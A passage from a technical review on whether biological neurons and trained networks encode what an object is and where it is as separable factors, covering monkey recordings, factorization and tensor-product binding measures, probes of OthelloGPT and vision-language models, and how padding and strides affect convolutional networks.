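The fifth experiment tested whether these neurons multiply any two factors. The researchers combined seven shapes in all possible pairs, one at each end of a horizontal bar, to make 49 objects. In 144 neurons, a sum of preferences for the left and right shapes fitted the responses better than a product. Ratan Murty and Arun suggest that neurons multiply signals that the brain needs to read out separately, such as identity and size, and add signals that it needs to combine, such as the parts of an object. They acknowledge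 that this conflicts with a 2009 finding by Winrich Freiwald and colleagues that neurons selective for faces multiply their responses to different facial features. Both operations could also come from divisive normalization, in which the pooled activity of many neurons divides the response of each one. The result can resemble either a sum or a product, depending on the circumstances.

### Reading identity and position from the same neurons

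Li and colleagues ran the clearest test of position itself. They recorded from 68 inferior temporal neurons in two monkeys while a star, a triangle and a cross appeared at the centre of gaze or slightly above or below it. Nine of the 33 scenes contained one shape, and the rest contained two or three. The monkeys had previously learned to identify these shapes at these positions, which may have influenced how the neurons responded.

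The neurons were far from invariant, with the median response to a neuron's preferred shape falling by 36 per cent between its best and worst positions. Even so, when each scene contained only one shape, linear classifiers could detect a given shape at any position with 69 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent. Accuracy was the same when the scenes also included two or three shapes. Classifiers that had to detect a shape at one particular position did slightly better, at 74 per cent. In a simulated population ten times larger, made from copies of the recorded neurons, accuracy rose to about 80 per cent for any position and 85 per cent for a particular one. The same neurons in the "what" pathway therefore carry information about both what objects are and where they are.

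Li and colleagues measured separability in the neurons that distinguished between the shapes, and the position test included 32 such neurons. Their index, the split-half correlation described earlier, averaged between 0.65 and 0.68, both when the position of a single shape varied and when other shapes appeared beside it. For a simulated population of neurons from the primary visual cortex, the averages were 0.05 or less. Noise limits how high the correlation can be for the recorded neurons, so the averages don't show how many of them were inseparable. The test used three shapes at three positions, so it could also miss changes in which shape a neuron preferred that more shapes or positions would reveal.

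### What makes a population easy to read

Li and colleagues then built artificial populations to vary one property of the neurons at a time. In the basic version, each unit had a preferred object and a preferred position. Its response to a single object was the product of two bell-shaped curves, one for object and one for position. By changing the width of the position curve, the researchers could set the units' sensitivity to position anywhere from high to none.

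The width of the tuning curves had little effect on how well classifiers could recognize an object at any position. Performance dropped only when the curves were so narrow that almost no units responded to parts of the image. Classifiers that used position-insensitive units did poorly at reporting which object was at a particular place, because those units carried information about identity but almost none about position. A population of fully invariant neurons would therefore be little better for recognizing objects and would lose information about where the objects were.

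The researchers also varied how the units responded to several objects at once. A unit's response could be the largest of its responses to the individual objects, or their sum, average or normalized sum. Classifiers recognized objects about equally well in all four cases, but did much worse when a unit's response to several objects was not systematically related to its responses to each one alone. Under all four rules, a unit that prefers object A to object B still does so when the same third object appears with each.

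This fits the earlier result that preserving the order of preferences matters more than keeping the response steady. The order of preferences also explained why simulated neurons from the primary visual cortex did badly. As more of them were added, their accuracy levelled off well below that of the simulated inferior temporal neurons, so a shortage of neurons was not the main problem.

Li and colleagues trained the classifiers in these simulations on objects at all the positions used in the test. The results therefore show that a simple classifier can learn to read such a population when given examples from every position, but not that it would recognize an object at a position where it had never seen that object. Li and colleagues note that broad position curves might help with recognition at new positions.

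### Is the product form there from the start?

Ratan Murty and Arun checked whether separability already appears earlier in the visual system. They presented their images to a standard model of neurons in the primary visual cortex and fitted the same products and sums to its units. The sum fitted better, and the multiplicative separability index was lower for the model than for the recorded inferior temporal neurons.

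A cell in the primary visual cortex responds to only a small part of the image, called its receptive field. When a star moves, a different piece of its outline falls within that field, and at some positions a triangle's edge may match the cell's preferred edge better than the star's does. The object that produces the strongest response then changes with position, even though the cell responds best to the same kind of edge throughout. Li and colleagues explain the near-zero scores of their simulated cells this way.

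Recordings from rats also suggest that the brain builds up tolerance to changes in position gradually. In *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017) recorded from 771 sites or single neurons in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized rats and three areas beside it. One example neuron in the primary visual cortex responded mostly to the amount of light that an object cast on its receptive field, while another in the area furthest along the pathway responded very differently to objects of similar brightness. Along this sequence of areas, single neurons and populations became better at distinguishing objects despite changes in position and size. Tolerance would be expected to improve if neurons became more separable, but it could also improve if they preserved only the order of their preferences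 among objects.

Ratan Murty and Arun also compared the monkeys' neurons with a deep convolutional network trained to classify objects in images. Of these results, this one is the most relevant to the question about agents. A sum again fitted the responses of the network's units better than a product did. The units' multiplicative separability was higher than that of the model of the primary visual cortex but lower than that of the monkeys' neurons. Both the product and the sum fitted better in later layers than in earlier ones, so training and depth together seem to produce units whose object preferences depend less on the version of the image.

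Ratan Murty and Arun caution against comparing the network's scores directly with the neurons' scores, because the network's come from leaving out one image at a time and the neurons' from splitting the trials in half. They combined the results of all four experiments, but only the first included any changes of position, so the difference they found mostly concerns rotation and viewpoint. The network was also trained to label objects correctly whatever their position, whereas an agent usually has to act on where things are.

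### Products in the parietal cortex

Some of the best-known examples of multiplication come from the parietal cortex, which is on the "where" pathway. In a gain field, the direction of an animal's gaze scales a neuron's response to a visual stimulus up or down without changing which stimuli the neuron responds to most strongly. Ratan Murty and Arun cite gain fields as the leading precedent for their result.

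*Stable readout of observed actions from format-dependent activity of monkey's anterior intraparietal* later applied their method to the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), a region involved in grasping and in watching others handle objects. Marco Lanzilotto and colleagues showed two monkeys videos of seven hand actions, such as grasping, dragging and squeezing. Each action appeared in four formats, with the actor sitting or standing and filmed from the front or the side. Of the 297 units recorded, 113 distinguished between actions in at least one format, but only 50 did so in more than one, and none was fully invariant to format.

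The product fit better than the sum by a much wider margin here than in the inferior temporal cortex, but this may be partly due to units that responded mainly to one format. Only the product can exactly fit a response table with a single active row.

The product can also fit better than the sum when a unit's preferred action changes between formats. The researchers ranked the units by how consistently they kept their preferred action across formats and split them into a stable and an unstable half. The product fit better in both halves. But a classifier that had to recognize actions in any format relied almost entirely on the stable half, and adding the unstable units did not significantly improve it. When the researchers trained a classifier on one format and tested it on another, it performed poorly. These results agree with Li and colleagues' simulations, in which a consistent order of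 preferences was what made a population easy to read.

The recordings have two limitations. Three quarters of the units were mixtures of several neurons that the electrodes could not tell apart, and a mixture can be inseparable even when each neuron in it is separable. The researchers also did not vary the position of the action on the screen, only the actor's posture and the camera angle. The study supports multiplication as a common way for neurons to combine signals, but it did not test whether parietal neurons separate what an object is from where it is.

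### How many neurons are separable?

| Area and animal | Factors | Result | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, mouse (Cowan and colleagues) | Distance from centre and time | 76% of 805 cells separable | Two products less than 100 times likelier than one |
| Primary visual cortex, adult cat (DeAngelis and colleagues) | Place and time | 47% of 91 simple cells nearly separable | Direction-selectivity score below 0.2 |
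| Auditory midbrain, monkey (cited by Massoudi and colleagues) | Pitch and time | About 70% separable | Earlier recordings |
| Auditory cortex, monkey (Massoudi and colleagues) | Pitch and time | 93% of 75 cells separable | Inseparability index of 0.3 or less |
| Inferior temporal cortex, monkey (Ratan Murty and Arun) | Object and size, position, rotation or viewpoint | No share; product better in 38 of 307 cells, sum in 8 | Significant difference in error |
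| Inferior temporal cortex, monkey (Li and colleagues) | Shape and position | No share; average correlation of 0.65 to 0.68 | Product tested on held-out trials |
| Area AIP, monkey (Lanzilotto and colleagues) | Action and visual format | No share; product better than sum on average | Product and sum tested on held-out trials |

The percentages in the table all concern place and time or pitch and time. For objects, the researchers reported averages and comparisons between models, which do not show what share of neurons is separable. For instance, the 38 neurons that favoured the product (12 per cent) are those in which the researchers could tell that a product fitted better than a sum. A neuron could pass this test even if neither model fitted it well, so 12 per cent is neither the share of separable neurons nor a minimum for it.

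The criteria also differ in how noise affects them. Cowan and colleagues counted a cell as separable unless there was strong evidence against it, so cells with noisy responses tended to count as separable. With a fixed cutoff on an index, noisy cells tend to count as inseparable. The share of cells counted as separable could therefore be high or low for the same neurons, depending on the rule.

Researchers also exclude many neurons before counting. Massoudi and colleagues kept only the 75 of 426 cells that followed the changing sounds well. DeAngelis and colleagues left out complex cells, a large class of neurons in the primary visual cortex whose responses are too nonlinear for their method. Li and colleagues tested position only in the 32 of 68 neurons that distinguished between the shapes. Each exclusion makes sense for its study, since a neuron with no reliable response has no meaningful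 response table, but the resulting shares describe only the neurons that suited the test. Anyone counting separable units in a trained agent would likewise have to decide whether to include units that rarely respond.

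## How separability differs from invariance, separate subspaces and binding

A separability index describes how one unit responds to one object at a time. Most research on trained networks instead measures whether the network's response stays the same when an object moves (invariance), whether identity and position change its activity in different directions (separate subspaces), or whether its activity represents which object is where (binding). An invariant unit is always separable, but no other implication holds in either direction between these properties and the separability of units.

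### Invariance

A unit is invariant to position if its response to an object stays the same wherever the object is. All the columns of its response table are then identical, so the table is the product of an object preference and a constant place preference, and the index is 1. The maze unit that responds to cheese anywhere is an example.

But a separable unit need not be invariant, because its response can depend strongly on position. The product unit introduced earlier responded to object A with 4 on the left, 8 in the middle and 2 on the right. A response of 4 is ambiguous, since B in the middle also produces it. Suppose a second unit has the same object preferences (4, 2, 1) but place preferences of 2, 1 and 2. Dividing the first unit's response by the second's cancels the object preference and leaves 0.5 on the left, 2 in the middle and 0.25 on the right, whatever the object. Once the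 place is known, either response identifies the object, so two separable units that are not invariant can together identify both the object and its place.

Position-invariant units could signal what an object is but not where it is, so the maze agent could not steer towards the cheese with such units alone. A drop in a unit's response when an object moves is evidence against position invariance, but not for or against separability. A unit can also be invariant to identity, as the corner unit is.

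### Separate subspaces in a population

The activity of two units can be plotted as a point on a plane, with one unit's response on each axis. The activity of a thousand units is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. The point moves when an object changes position or when another object replaces it. Identity and position have factorized subspaces if the directions in which the point moves when identity changes are at right angles to those in which it moves when position changes.

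This is a property of the population, and the individual units can be inseparable. Suppose an identity signal is 1 for object A and –1 for object B, and a position signal is 1 on the left and –1 on the right. Each cell in the table gives the responses of both units in a pair. In the inseparable pair, the first unit adds the two signals, and the second subtracts the position signal from the identity signal. In the separable pair, both units are exact products.

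| Object and place | Inseparable pair | Separable pair |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | 2, 0 | 6, 2 |
| A, right | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |
| B, left | 0, –2 | 2, 2 |
| B, right | –2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Separability index of each unit | 0.5 | 1 |
| Factorization of position | 1 | 0.17 |
| Invariance to position | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In the inseparable pair, moving either object from left to right lowers the first unit's response by 2 and raises the second's by 2. Neither unit is separable, but the sum of their responses is invariant to position, at 2 for A and –2 for B, and the difference depends only on position.

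The last two rows use measures that Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, defined for brains and artificial networks. To measure the factorization of position, they first average the responses to each object over all positions. They find the directions in which these averages differ most, keeping enough of them to cover 90 per cent of the variance. They then calculate how much of the variance caused by position lies within those directions:

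factorization = 1 − (variance from position within the other variables' directions) / (all variance from position)

In the separable pair, the average responses to A and B differ only in the first unit. Moving A changes the first unit's response by 3 and the second's by 1, and moving B changes both by 1. The squares of these changes sum to 12, and 10 of that comes from the first unit. Five sixths of the variance from position therefore lies in the direction that distinguishes the objects, which leaves a factorization of 1/6, or about 0.17.

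Invariance is 1 minus the share of the total variance that position causes. The separable pair scores slightly higher on this measure even though it keeps identity and position apart much less well. Factorization is undefined for a fully invariant population because position causes no variance in it.

The objects can still be told apart when factorization is low. In the separable pair, subtracting twice the second response from the first gives a positive number for A and a negative one for B at both places. But such a readout is harder to learn from noisy data. Lindsey and Issa simulated ten two-valued variables, each with its own direction, and tilted two of the directions towards each other. A linear classifier trained on a few noisy examples got worse as these two directions became more aligned, although the variables remained linearly separable.

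A high factorization score does not guarantee that a readout will transfer between objects either. Suppose there are four units, and each responds to one object (A or B) at one place (left or right). Their factorization is 1, because moving an object does not change activity along the direction that separates the average responses to A and B. Yet a position readout that subtracts the A-right unit from the A-left unit gives zero for B at both places. Lindsey and Issa deliberately leave open how a variable is arranged within its own subspace, so their measure does not detect this failure.

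### Factorization in brains and trained networks

Lindsey and Issa applied their measure to existing recordings from monkeys that had seen 64 objects in varying poses on varying backgrounds. The recordings came from 128 sites in V4, a middle stage of the "what" pathway, and 128 sites in the inferior temporal cortex. Both invariance and the factorization of identity from the other variables increased from V4 to the inferior temporal cortex. In both areas, factorization was also higher than when the researchers shuffled the object labels. They needed this comparison because random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so factorization could look high by chance.

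To test whether factorization helps a classifier, the researchers altered the recorded data. They found the directions in which the average responses to different objects differed most, and the directions in which responses to the same object varied most as its pose and background changed. They then rotated the averages to align the first set of directions with the second. This preserved the distances between the averages and the spread of responses around each one. Invariance was unchanged, but factorization fell, and linear classifiers became much worse at identifying objects from either area's responses.

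The rotation aligns the two sets of directions as closely as possible, so the test measures the damage from an extreme overlap rather than how much factorization contributes to the natural improvement between V4 and the inferior temporal cortex.

The researchers also tested many artificial networks. For each of 100 scenes, they made ten versions varying the object's pose, ten varying the background, ten varying the lighting and ten varying the camera viewpoint, for a total of 4,000 images. Factorization of all four variables was higher in the late layers of trained networks than in a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, with random weights. Training usually increased invariance to background and lighting but reduced invariance to pose and viewpoint. The trained networks thus became more sensitive to an object's position and orientation, but encoded this information in separate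 directions from other information.

Networks with higher factorization also predicted brain activity and behaviour better across 12 datasets from monkeys and humans, including recordings from neurons, brain scans and errors in recognizing objects. Networks with greater invariance to background and lighting also tended to predict better, but those with greater invariance to pose and viewpoint did not. How well a network classified objects helped to predict how closely it matched the brain, and adding factorization improved that prediction. Adding the number of dimensions that a network's activity occupied did not improve the prediction for neural recordings and brain scans.

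These are correlations across networks that differ in many ways, so something other than factorization may make a network resemble the brain. The pose variable also combines position with rotation and size, so its score does not measure position alone. The networks learned from images without choosing any actions, mostly by classifying the images or by learning that two altered versions of an image belong together.

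Lindsey and Issa point out that the same score could come from neurons that each represent one variable or from neurons that each mix several. Their results are therefore compatible with both separable and inseparable neurons, and with Ratan Murty and Arun's finding that a sum fitted the units of a trained network better than a product. If every unit adds an object signal to a position signal, a given move changes each unit's activity by the same amount whatever the object is, which makes object and position easy to separate.

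### Binding and the two keys

So far, each scene has contained a single object. When there are several, a network may correctly represent every object and every place but not which object is in which place. Matching each object to its place is called binding.

Suppose a level of Heist contains a red key and a blue key, one on the left and one on the right. An additive code could have four units, for red, blue, left and right. Each unit is separable, and identity and position affect different units, so factorization is perfect. A product code could have one unit for each combination of colour and place. The table also includes a switching pair. Its first unit responds to red on the left or blue on the right, and its second responds to the other two combinations. In all three codes, the response to two keys is the sum of the responses to each key.

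| Scene | Additive code (red, blue, left, right) | Product code (red-left, red-right, blue-left, blue-right) | Switching pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Blue left, red right | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

The additive code gives the same activity for both scenes because the order of addition makes no difference: (red + left) + (blue + right) equals (blue + left) + (red + right). No later layer can therefore distinguish the scenes, and an agent that needed the red key could not use this code to decide which way to go. Multiplying each color by its position before adding gives different results for the two scenes: red × left + blue × right and blue × left + red × right.

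The switching pair also distinguishes the two scenes, although both its units are inseparable. But when only one key is present, a red key on the left produces the same activity as a blue key on the right. Separable units are therefore unnecessary for binding two keys that are always present, and even perfectly separable units don't guarantee binding.

Adding colour and place signals loses the pairing only when the network combines the raw sums for the different keys. If it rectifies each key's sum before combining them, the two scenes can produce different activity, because rectification can turn a sum into a product, as described earlier.

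### Tensor products

The product code in the table needs a separate unit for every combination. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky developed a more general version in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He describes each object and each place by a list of numbers. The tensor product of two lists contains each number in the first multiplied by each number in the second. To represent a scene, Smolensky takes the tensor product of each object with its place and adds the results. He calls the objects fillers and their places roles.

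For example, let red be (2, 1), blue (1, 3), left (1, 1) and right (1, –1). Each scene becomes a table with two rows and two columns:

| Scene | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Red left, blue right | 3, 1 | 4, –2 |
| Blue left, red right | 3, –1 | 4, 2 |

In the first scene, red × left contributes the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and blue × right contributes (1, −1) and (3, −3), so the summed rows are (3, 1) and (4, −2). We can find what is on the left by multiplying each summed row by the left list, entry by entry, adding the products, and dividing by 2, the sum of the left list's squared entries. The first row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which together make (2, 1), the list for red. The same steps with the right list give (1, 3), the list for blue.

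This procedure, called unbinding, is exact here because the lists for left and right are at right angles. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* explains that exact unbinding only requires the roles to be linearly independent, meaning that no role's list is a weighted sum of the others. If there are more roles than numbers in each list, independence is impossible and items interfere with one another. In return, similar places can have similar lists, so what a network learns about one place can carry over to its neighbours. A code with a separate unit for each combination has no such overlap.

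For a single object, each number in a tensor product is one number for the object times one number for its place, so it is exactly separable. However, a network may mix these numbers in weighted sums, as the sum and difference units did earlier, so its units need not be separable even if its activity has a tensor product structure.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, allowed for such mixing when they looked for tensor products in networks not designed to use them. They trained a formula made of fillers, roles and one final weighted sum to imitate a network's activations, then substituted the formula's output for those activations. This mostly preserved the network's behaviour, both in small networks trained to manipulate lists and in seven language models. Editing a word's role also changed behaviour as predicted. When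 they changed the role of "clever" from the subject's adjective to the object's, the model behaved as if its input described a clever lawyer rather than a clever doctor.

The formula also worked for some combinations left out of the fitting. When the researchers fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, it still predicted the activations for sentences in which that word was the subject. This would be difficult if the network stored every pairing of word and role separately. The roles here are positions in sentences and lists, so the result shows that training can produce this structure, but not that it does so for objects in images.

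### Squares and colours in a model of Othello

Research on a board game comes closer to the question of "what" and "where". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, a model that earlier researchers had trained on the moves of 20 million games of Othello. OthelloGPT is a transformer, a network that processes its input as a sequence of pieces called tokens. It receives only the names of the squares played and predicts which moves are legal next. Probes can nevertheless recover the state of the board from its activations.

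Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold a piece of the player about to move, or hold an opponent's piece. Lee and colleagues call these three states colours. Ordinary linear probes use a separate direction, a list of 512 weights, for each combination of square and colour, which makes 192 directions and 98,304 weights. They identify a square's colour correctly 99 per cent of the time.

The researchers then trained a tensor product probe, which learns a list of 52 numbers for each square, a list of two numbers for each colour, and a map that turns the model's 512 activations into a 52-by-2 table. To score a colour on a square, the probe multiplies this table by the square's list and the colour's list. It also reached 99 per cent, with only 56,582 weights. Multiplying a square's list by a colour's list and passing the result back through the map gives a direction in the original activations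 for each of the 192 combinations. In a version with 56 numbers per square, these directions closely matched those that the linear probes had learned independently.

To test whether the model used these directions, Lee and colleagues changed the colour of a square in the probe's table, converted the change back into activations, and added the result to the model's own activations. The model then predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board, with almost no errors over 1,000 test cases. This also worked when they altered several squares at once. They tried a range of intervention strengths for each test case, which makes a low error easier to achieve. The results are still good evidence that the model uses the directions. But interventions with ordinary linear probes worked about as well, so the results do not show that the model builds the directions from separate square and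 colour factors.

A probe of this form can also succeed when no such factors exist. With 64 numbers per square, the probe can give each square its own number, and the map can then supply separate directions for every square. The probe can therefore reproduce any set of linear probes, however unrelated they are. Two numbers per colour are enough for three colours because only the differences between the three scores affect the probabilities. Lee and colleagues explain this and, as expected, found near-perfect agreement with the linear probes at that size.

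Evidence of shared structure therefore has to come from smaller probes. Comparing a smaller probe with the usual count of 98,304 weights overstates the saving, because that count includes three directions per square when two are enough. Two per square gives 128 directions of 512 weights each, or 65,536 weights. The smaller probe's 56,582 weights are 86 per cent of that total, compared with 58 per cent of the usual count.

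The researchers also checked whether any compression would have worked as well, by approximating the linear probes' weights with singular value decomposition. With about as many weights as the tensor product probe, the approximation identified only 85 per cent of squares correctly. It needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99 per cent. This favours the tensor product, but the comparison is not quite even, because the tensor product probe was trained to identify the squares, whereas the decomposition only approximated existing weights. At equal size, the decomposition also had 80 directions, compared with 104 for the tensor product probe.

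The arrangement of the square lists is stronger evidence. About 60 per cent of each square's nearest neighbours in the 52-number space were also its neighbours on the board, although the probe was not told which squares were adjacent. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54 per cent of the variance in how similar their lists were. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24 per cent, so some of the pattern comes from which positions arise in Othello. For boards with randomly coloured squares, it was 3 per cent.

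High accuracy shows that tensor products are enough to read the board from OthelloGPT's activations, but the activations could contain much else. Lee and colleagues do not claim that OthelloGPT computes these products or keeps squares and colours in separate subspaces. The result is still useful for studies of agents because it shows that many separate "object at place" directions can share a smaller set of factors.

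### Binding in models that process images

Some recent studies have looked for binding in networks that receive images, but none of these networks is an agent trained on a game. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and represents each one with a token. The tokens exchange information through attention, which multiplies one token's "query" by another's "key" to determine how much information passes between them.

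Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge whether two patches belonged to the same object. The best probe, which multiplied the activations of the two patches, was right 90.2 per cent of the time. Always answering "different" would have scored 72.6 per cent. The probe outperformed one that added a score for each patch, but this is weak evidence about how the network stores the information. Suppose every patch from one car scores a and every patch from another scores b. Two patches from the same car then total 2a or 2b, and a mixed pair totals a + b, which is halfway between, so no threshold can put both same-car pairs above it and the mixed pair below.

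In the middle layers, the probe could distinguish identical cars in one image. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the cars together, and the position of each patch became harder to decode. Li, Salehi and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to tell similar objects apart and later discards it. When they shuffled the part of the activations that carried the signal, the network became worse at outlining individual objects.

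Part of the probe's success reflects the distance between patches. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that probes were less likely to classify two patches as parts of the same object when the patches were further apart. Binding was weaker for large objects, and objects of the same class were harder to distinguish than objects of different classes. The signal therefore seems to combine an object's identity with local continuity, rather than label the whole object equally.

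Identity and place can be measured more directly in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed various objects at each point of a 4-by-4 grid and showed the images to 11 models. They recorded the activations at the word naming the object in the question. They then subtracted each object's average activation over all places and averaged the remainders over objects. This gives each place a "spatial ID" that does not depend on the object.

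The researchers then added and subtracted spatial IDs while the models answered questions about photographs. In the median model, this reversed the preference between "left" and "right" in about 64 per cent of cases, compared with 29.5 per cent for random changes of the same size. The models therefore use a position signal that different objects share. But averaging over objects removes any interaction between object and place, so the experiment does not show how small that interaction is.

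Although the additive code for the two keys failed, an additive signal can support binding in a transformer because a transformer has many tokens. If each object has its own token, the network can add "left" to the red key's token and "right" to the blue key's token without mixing the two sums.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) traced how the model Qwen2-VL uses such signals. When it describes an object, its middle layers represent where the object is, and later layers retrieve the colour and shape found there. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions and used it to swap the position signals of two objects. The model then reported the colour of the wrong object in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. Because the same difference worked for various objects, the signal for place must be largely independent of identity.

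Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that the position signal extends beyond the objects into strips of background that line up with each one. Swapping the tokens of two squares did not reliably change a model's answer about what was on the left or right, but swapping the squares together with their strips did. Recording only from the tokens on an object would therefore miss much of the code for its position.

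Cui and colleagues also strengthened the position signal for photographs that models had answered wrongly. This corrected 40 per cent of the errors in one model and 54 per cent in another, while random changes corrected 10 and 13 per cent. A signal learned from one set of images worked as well on a second set as a signal learned from the second set, which again suggests that the models represent position in much the same way for different objects.

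These codes still fail when objects are similar. Assouel and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL grids of 16 coloured shapes and asked it to describe the one missing from a caption. It was right 79 per cent of the time when the objects had distinctive features, but 59 per cent when many shared a colour or shape. The position signal was also weaker in these grids. Replacing it with the average signal from the distinctive grids raised accuracy to 70 per cent, so a poor code for "where" caused part of the confusion about "what". Training a model to point to objects by writing out their coordinates also helps. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri and Campbell, 2026) reports that such a model learns to search the image one object at a time, which reduces the interference between objects.

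## What convolution gives by design, and what breaks it

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so one might expect its units to separate "what" from "where" automatically. To see what the design does guarantee, imagine an image without edges and a network that moves its filters one pixel at a time. If an object moves three pixels to the right, each filter meets the same pixel values three positions further along, so all the activity that the object causes also moves three pixels to the right. Rectification treats each position separately and does not change this, so the same holds in every later layer. The response of channel c at position p to object o at position q therefore depends on the two positions only through the distance between them:

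R = φ(c, o, p − q)

This property is called equivariance. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, warn that people often confuse it with invariance.

According to the formula, the unit one position to the right has the same response table with its columns shifted by one, so all units in a channel have the same preferences relative to their own positions. But a unit is separable only if φ(c, o, p − q) is an object preference times a function of distance. This means the response must fall off with distance in the same way for every object, which convolution doesn't require.

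Two objects of different widths are enough to break it. In an image with a single row of pixels, let the narrow object be one bright pixel and the wide object three. A filter with weights –1, 2 and –1 responds to pixels that are brighter than their neighbours. After rectification, a unit with this filter responds as follows:

| Object | 2 pixels left of the unit | 1 pixel left | Centred | 1 pixel right | 2 pixels right |
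|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The unit responds more strongly to the narrow object when the objects are centred, and to the wide one when they are a pixel to either side. Its separability index is 0.67, and the lowest possible value for two objects is 0.5. All the other units in the channel switch in the same way.

The result also depends on what the experimenter records. The largest value in the channel's map is 2 for the narrow object and 1 for the wide one, so it depends on the object but not on its position. The sum of the map is 2 for both objects, so it does not distinguish them. If the experimenter records a single unit but tests positions three pixels apart, at most one column of the table has nonzero values, and the index is 1.

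If objects have the same outline and differ only in brightness, this filter's responses to them are separable. If they differ in colour, the responses are separable only if the filter's weights for red and green have the same layout. A filter that responds to red in the centre and green around it would give inseparable responses even to two differently coloured keys of identical shape.

### How borders reveal position

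A filter centred on a pixel at the edge of an image needs values from outside the image. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, called zero padding. The IMPALA-style network needs padding because its maps keep their size through each convolution.

Padding lets a filter respond differently near an edge. For example, a filter that copies the pixel on its right shifts the picture one pixel to the left. A bright pixel in the leftmost column then falls off the map, so the map's largest value is 0 for a pixel in that column and 1 for a pixel anywhere else. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5-by-5 filter, followed by global max pooling, to report whether an image patch was at the top left or the bottom right, and it made no errors.

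Deeper networks can detect position far from the edge. Kayhan and van Gemert repeated the test with photographs inside increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, could still tell the two places apart when the border was 128 pixels wide. In the maze agent's 64-pixel image, no point is more than 32 pixels from an edge. At the layer where Mini and colleagues made most of their measurements, at least nine in ten units have a receptive field that crosses the edge.

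Another of their experiments resembles the training of the maze agent. The network was trained to classify whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top and the other pairs near the bottom, so the network could use either the order of the blocks or their vertical position. The researchers then tested it with the vertical positions swapped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four ways of handling the border.

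| Border handling | Heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Values wrap around from the opposite edge | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| Extra zero padding, so that every filter weight meets every pixel | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With the usual padding, the network relied almost entirely on height, even though it had only convolutional layers and global max pooling. Extra padding removed this cue and made the network learn the order of the blocks, but it then scored about ten percentage points lower on images like those in training.

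In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) looked for position signals in networks trained to classify photographs. They froze each network and trained one small convolutional layer to turn its activations into an image that gets steadily brighter from left to right, whatever the photograph shows. The output's correlation with the target was 0.93 for ResNet-152 and 0.74 for VGG16. When the small layer received the photograph itself instead of the activations, the correlation was 0.01. The small layer also worked with the networks' activations for black images, so the signal did not depend on what the photographs showed.

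Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation to 0.38. The position signal was also stronger in later layers, as expected if it spreads inwards from the edges. The correlation was 0.98 for a version of VGG16 trained to outline objects, so training on a task that requires position, as steering an agent does, seems to strengthen the signal. The readout for ResNet-152 made its largest errors on faces, animals and other objects, which suggests that object and position signals interfere with each other.

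In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude that networks without padding cannot encode position. Yet the unpadded network in the red and green test relied entirely on height. The two results are compatible because they concern different readouts. Without padding, every unit's receptive field lies inside the image, so the formula above holds exactly and no unit's response reveals where the unit is. But the filter is never centred on the outermost pixels, so only some of its weights ever reach an object at the edge. The largest value in the whole map can therefore depend on where the object is.

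Position signals from padding may also matter in control. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a convolutional network that plans flight paths for drones. Removing the network's explicit code for position made little difference to performance, and its designers attribute this to zero padding.

### Strides and pooling

Many networks keep only some of the positions in a map, which also breaks the guarantee. Suppose the layer in the example above keeps only the values at even positions. When the objects are at even positions, the narrow one produces a 2 and the wide one produces nothing, but at odd positions the narrow one produces nothing and the wide one produces two 1s. The object that activates the channel most therefore changes every time the objects move by one pixel. Max pooling avoids this here, because taking the larger value in each neighbouring pair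 preserves a 2 for the narrow object and a 1 for the wide one.

If neighbouring units are j pixels apart, the guarantee covers only moves by multiples of j pixels. At the maze agent's layer, j is 4, but a maze square is 2.56 pixels wide. Moving the cheese to another square in the same row or column never shifts it by an exact multiple of 4 pixels, so the guarantee is only approximate here, even away from the borders.

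Blurring the maps before discarding positions reduces the problem. Kayhan and van Gemert measured how often ResNet-18 gave the same label to two shifted copies of a photograph. Blurring raised the figure from 86.4 to 88.3 per cent, and adding extra padding raised it to 90.0 per cent.

### Testing the weights of a dense layer

A dense layer does not share weights between positions, so it has no such guarantee. In the basic IMPALA network, each dense unit's weights form a table of 32 channels by 64 positions. Singular value decomposition can give an index of how closely this table matches a product of channel weights a(c) and position weights b(p). For random weights with mean zero, the index would be about 0.09.

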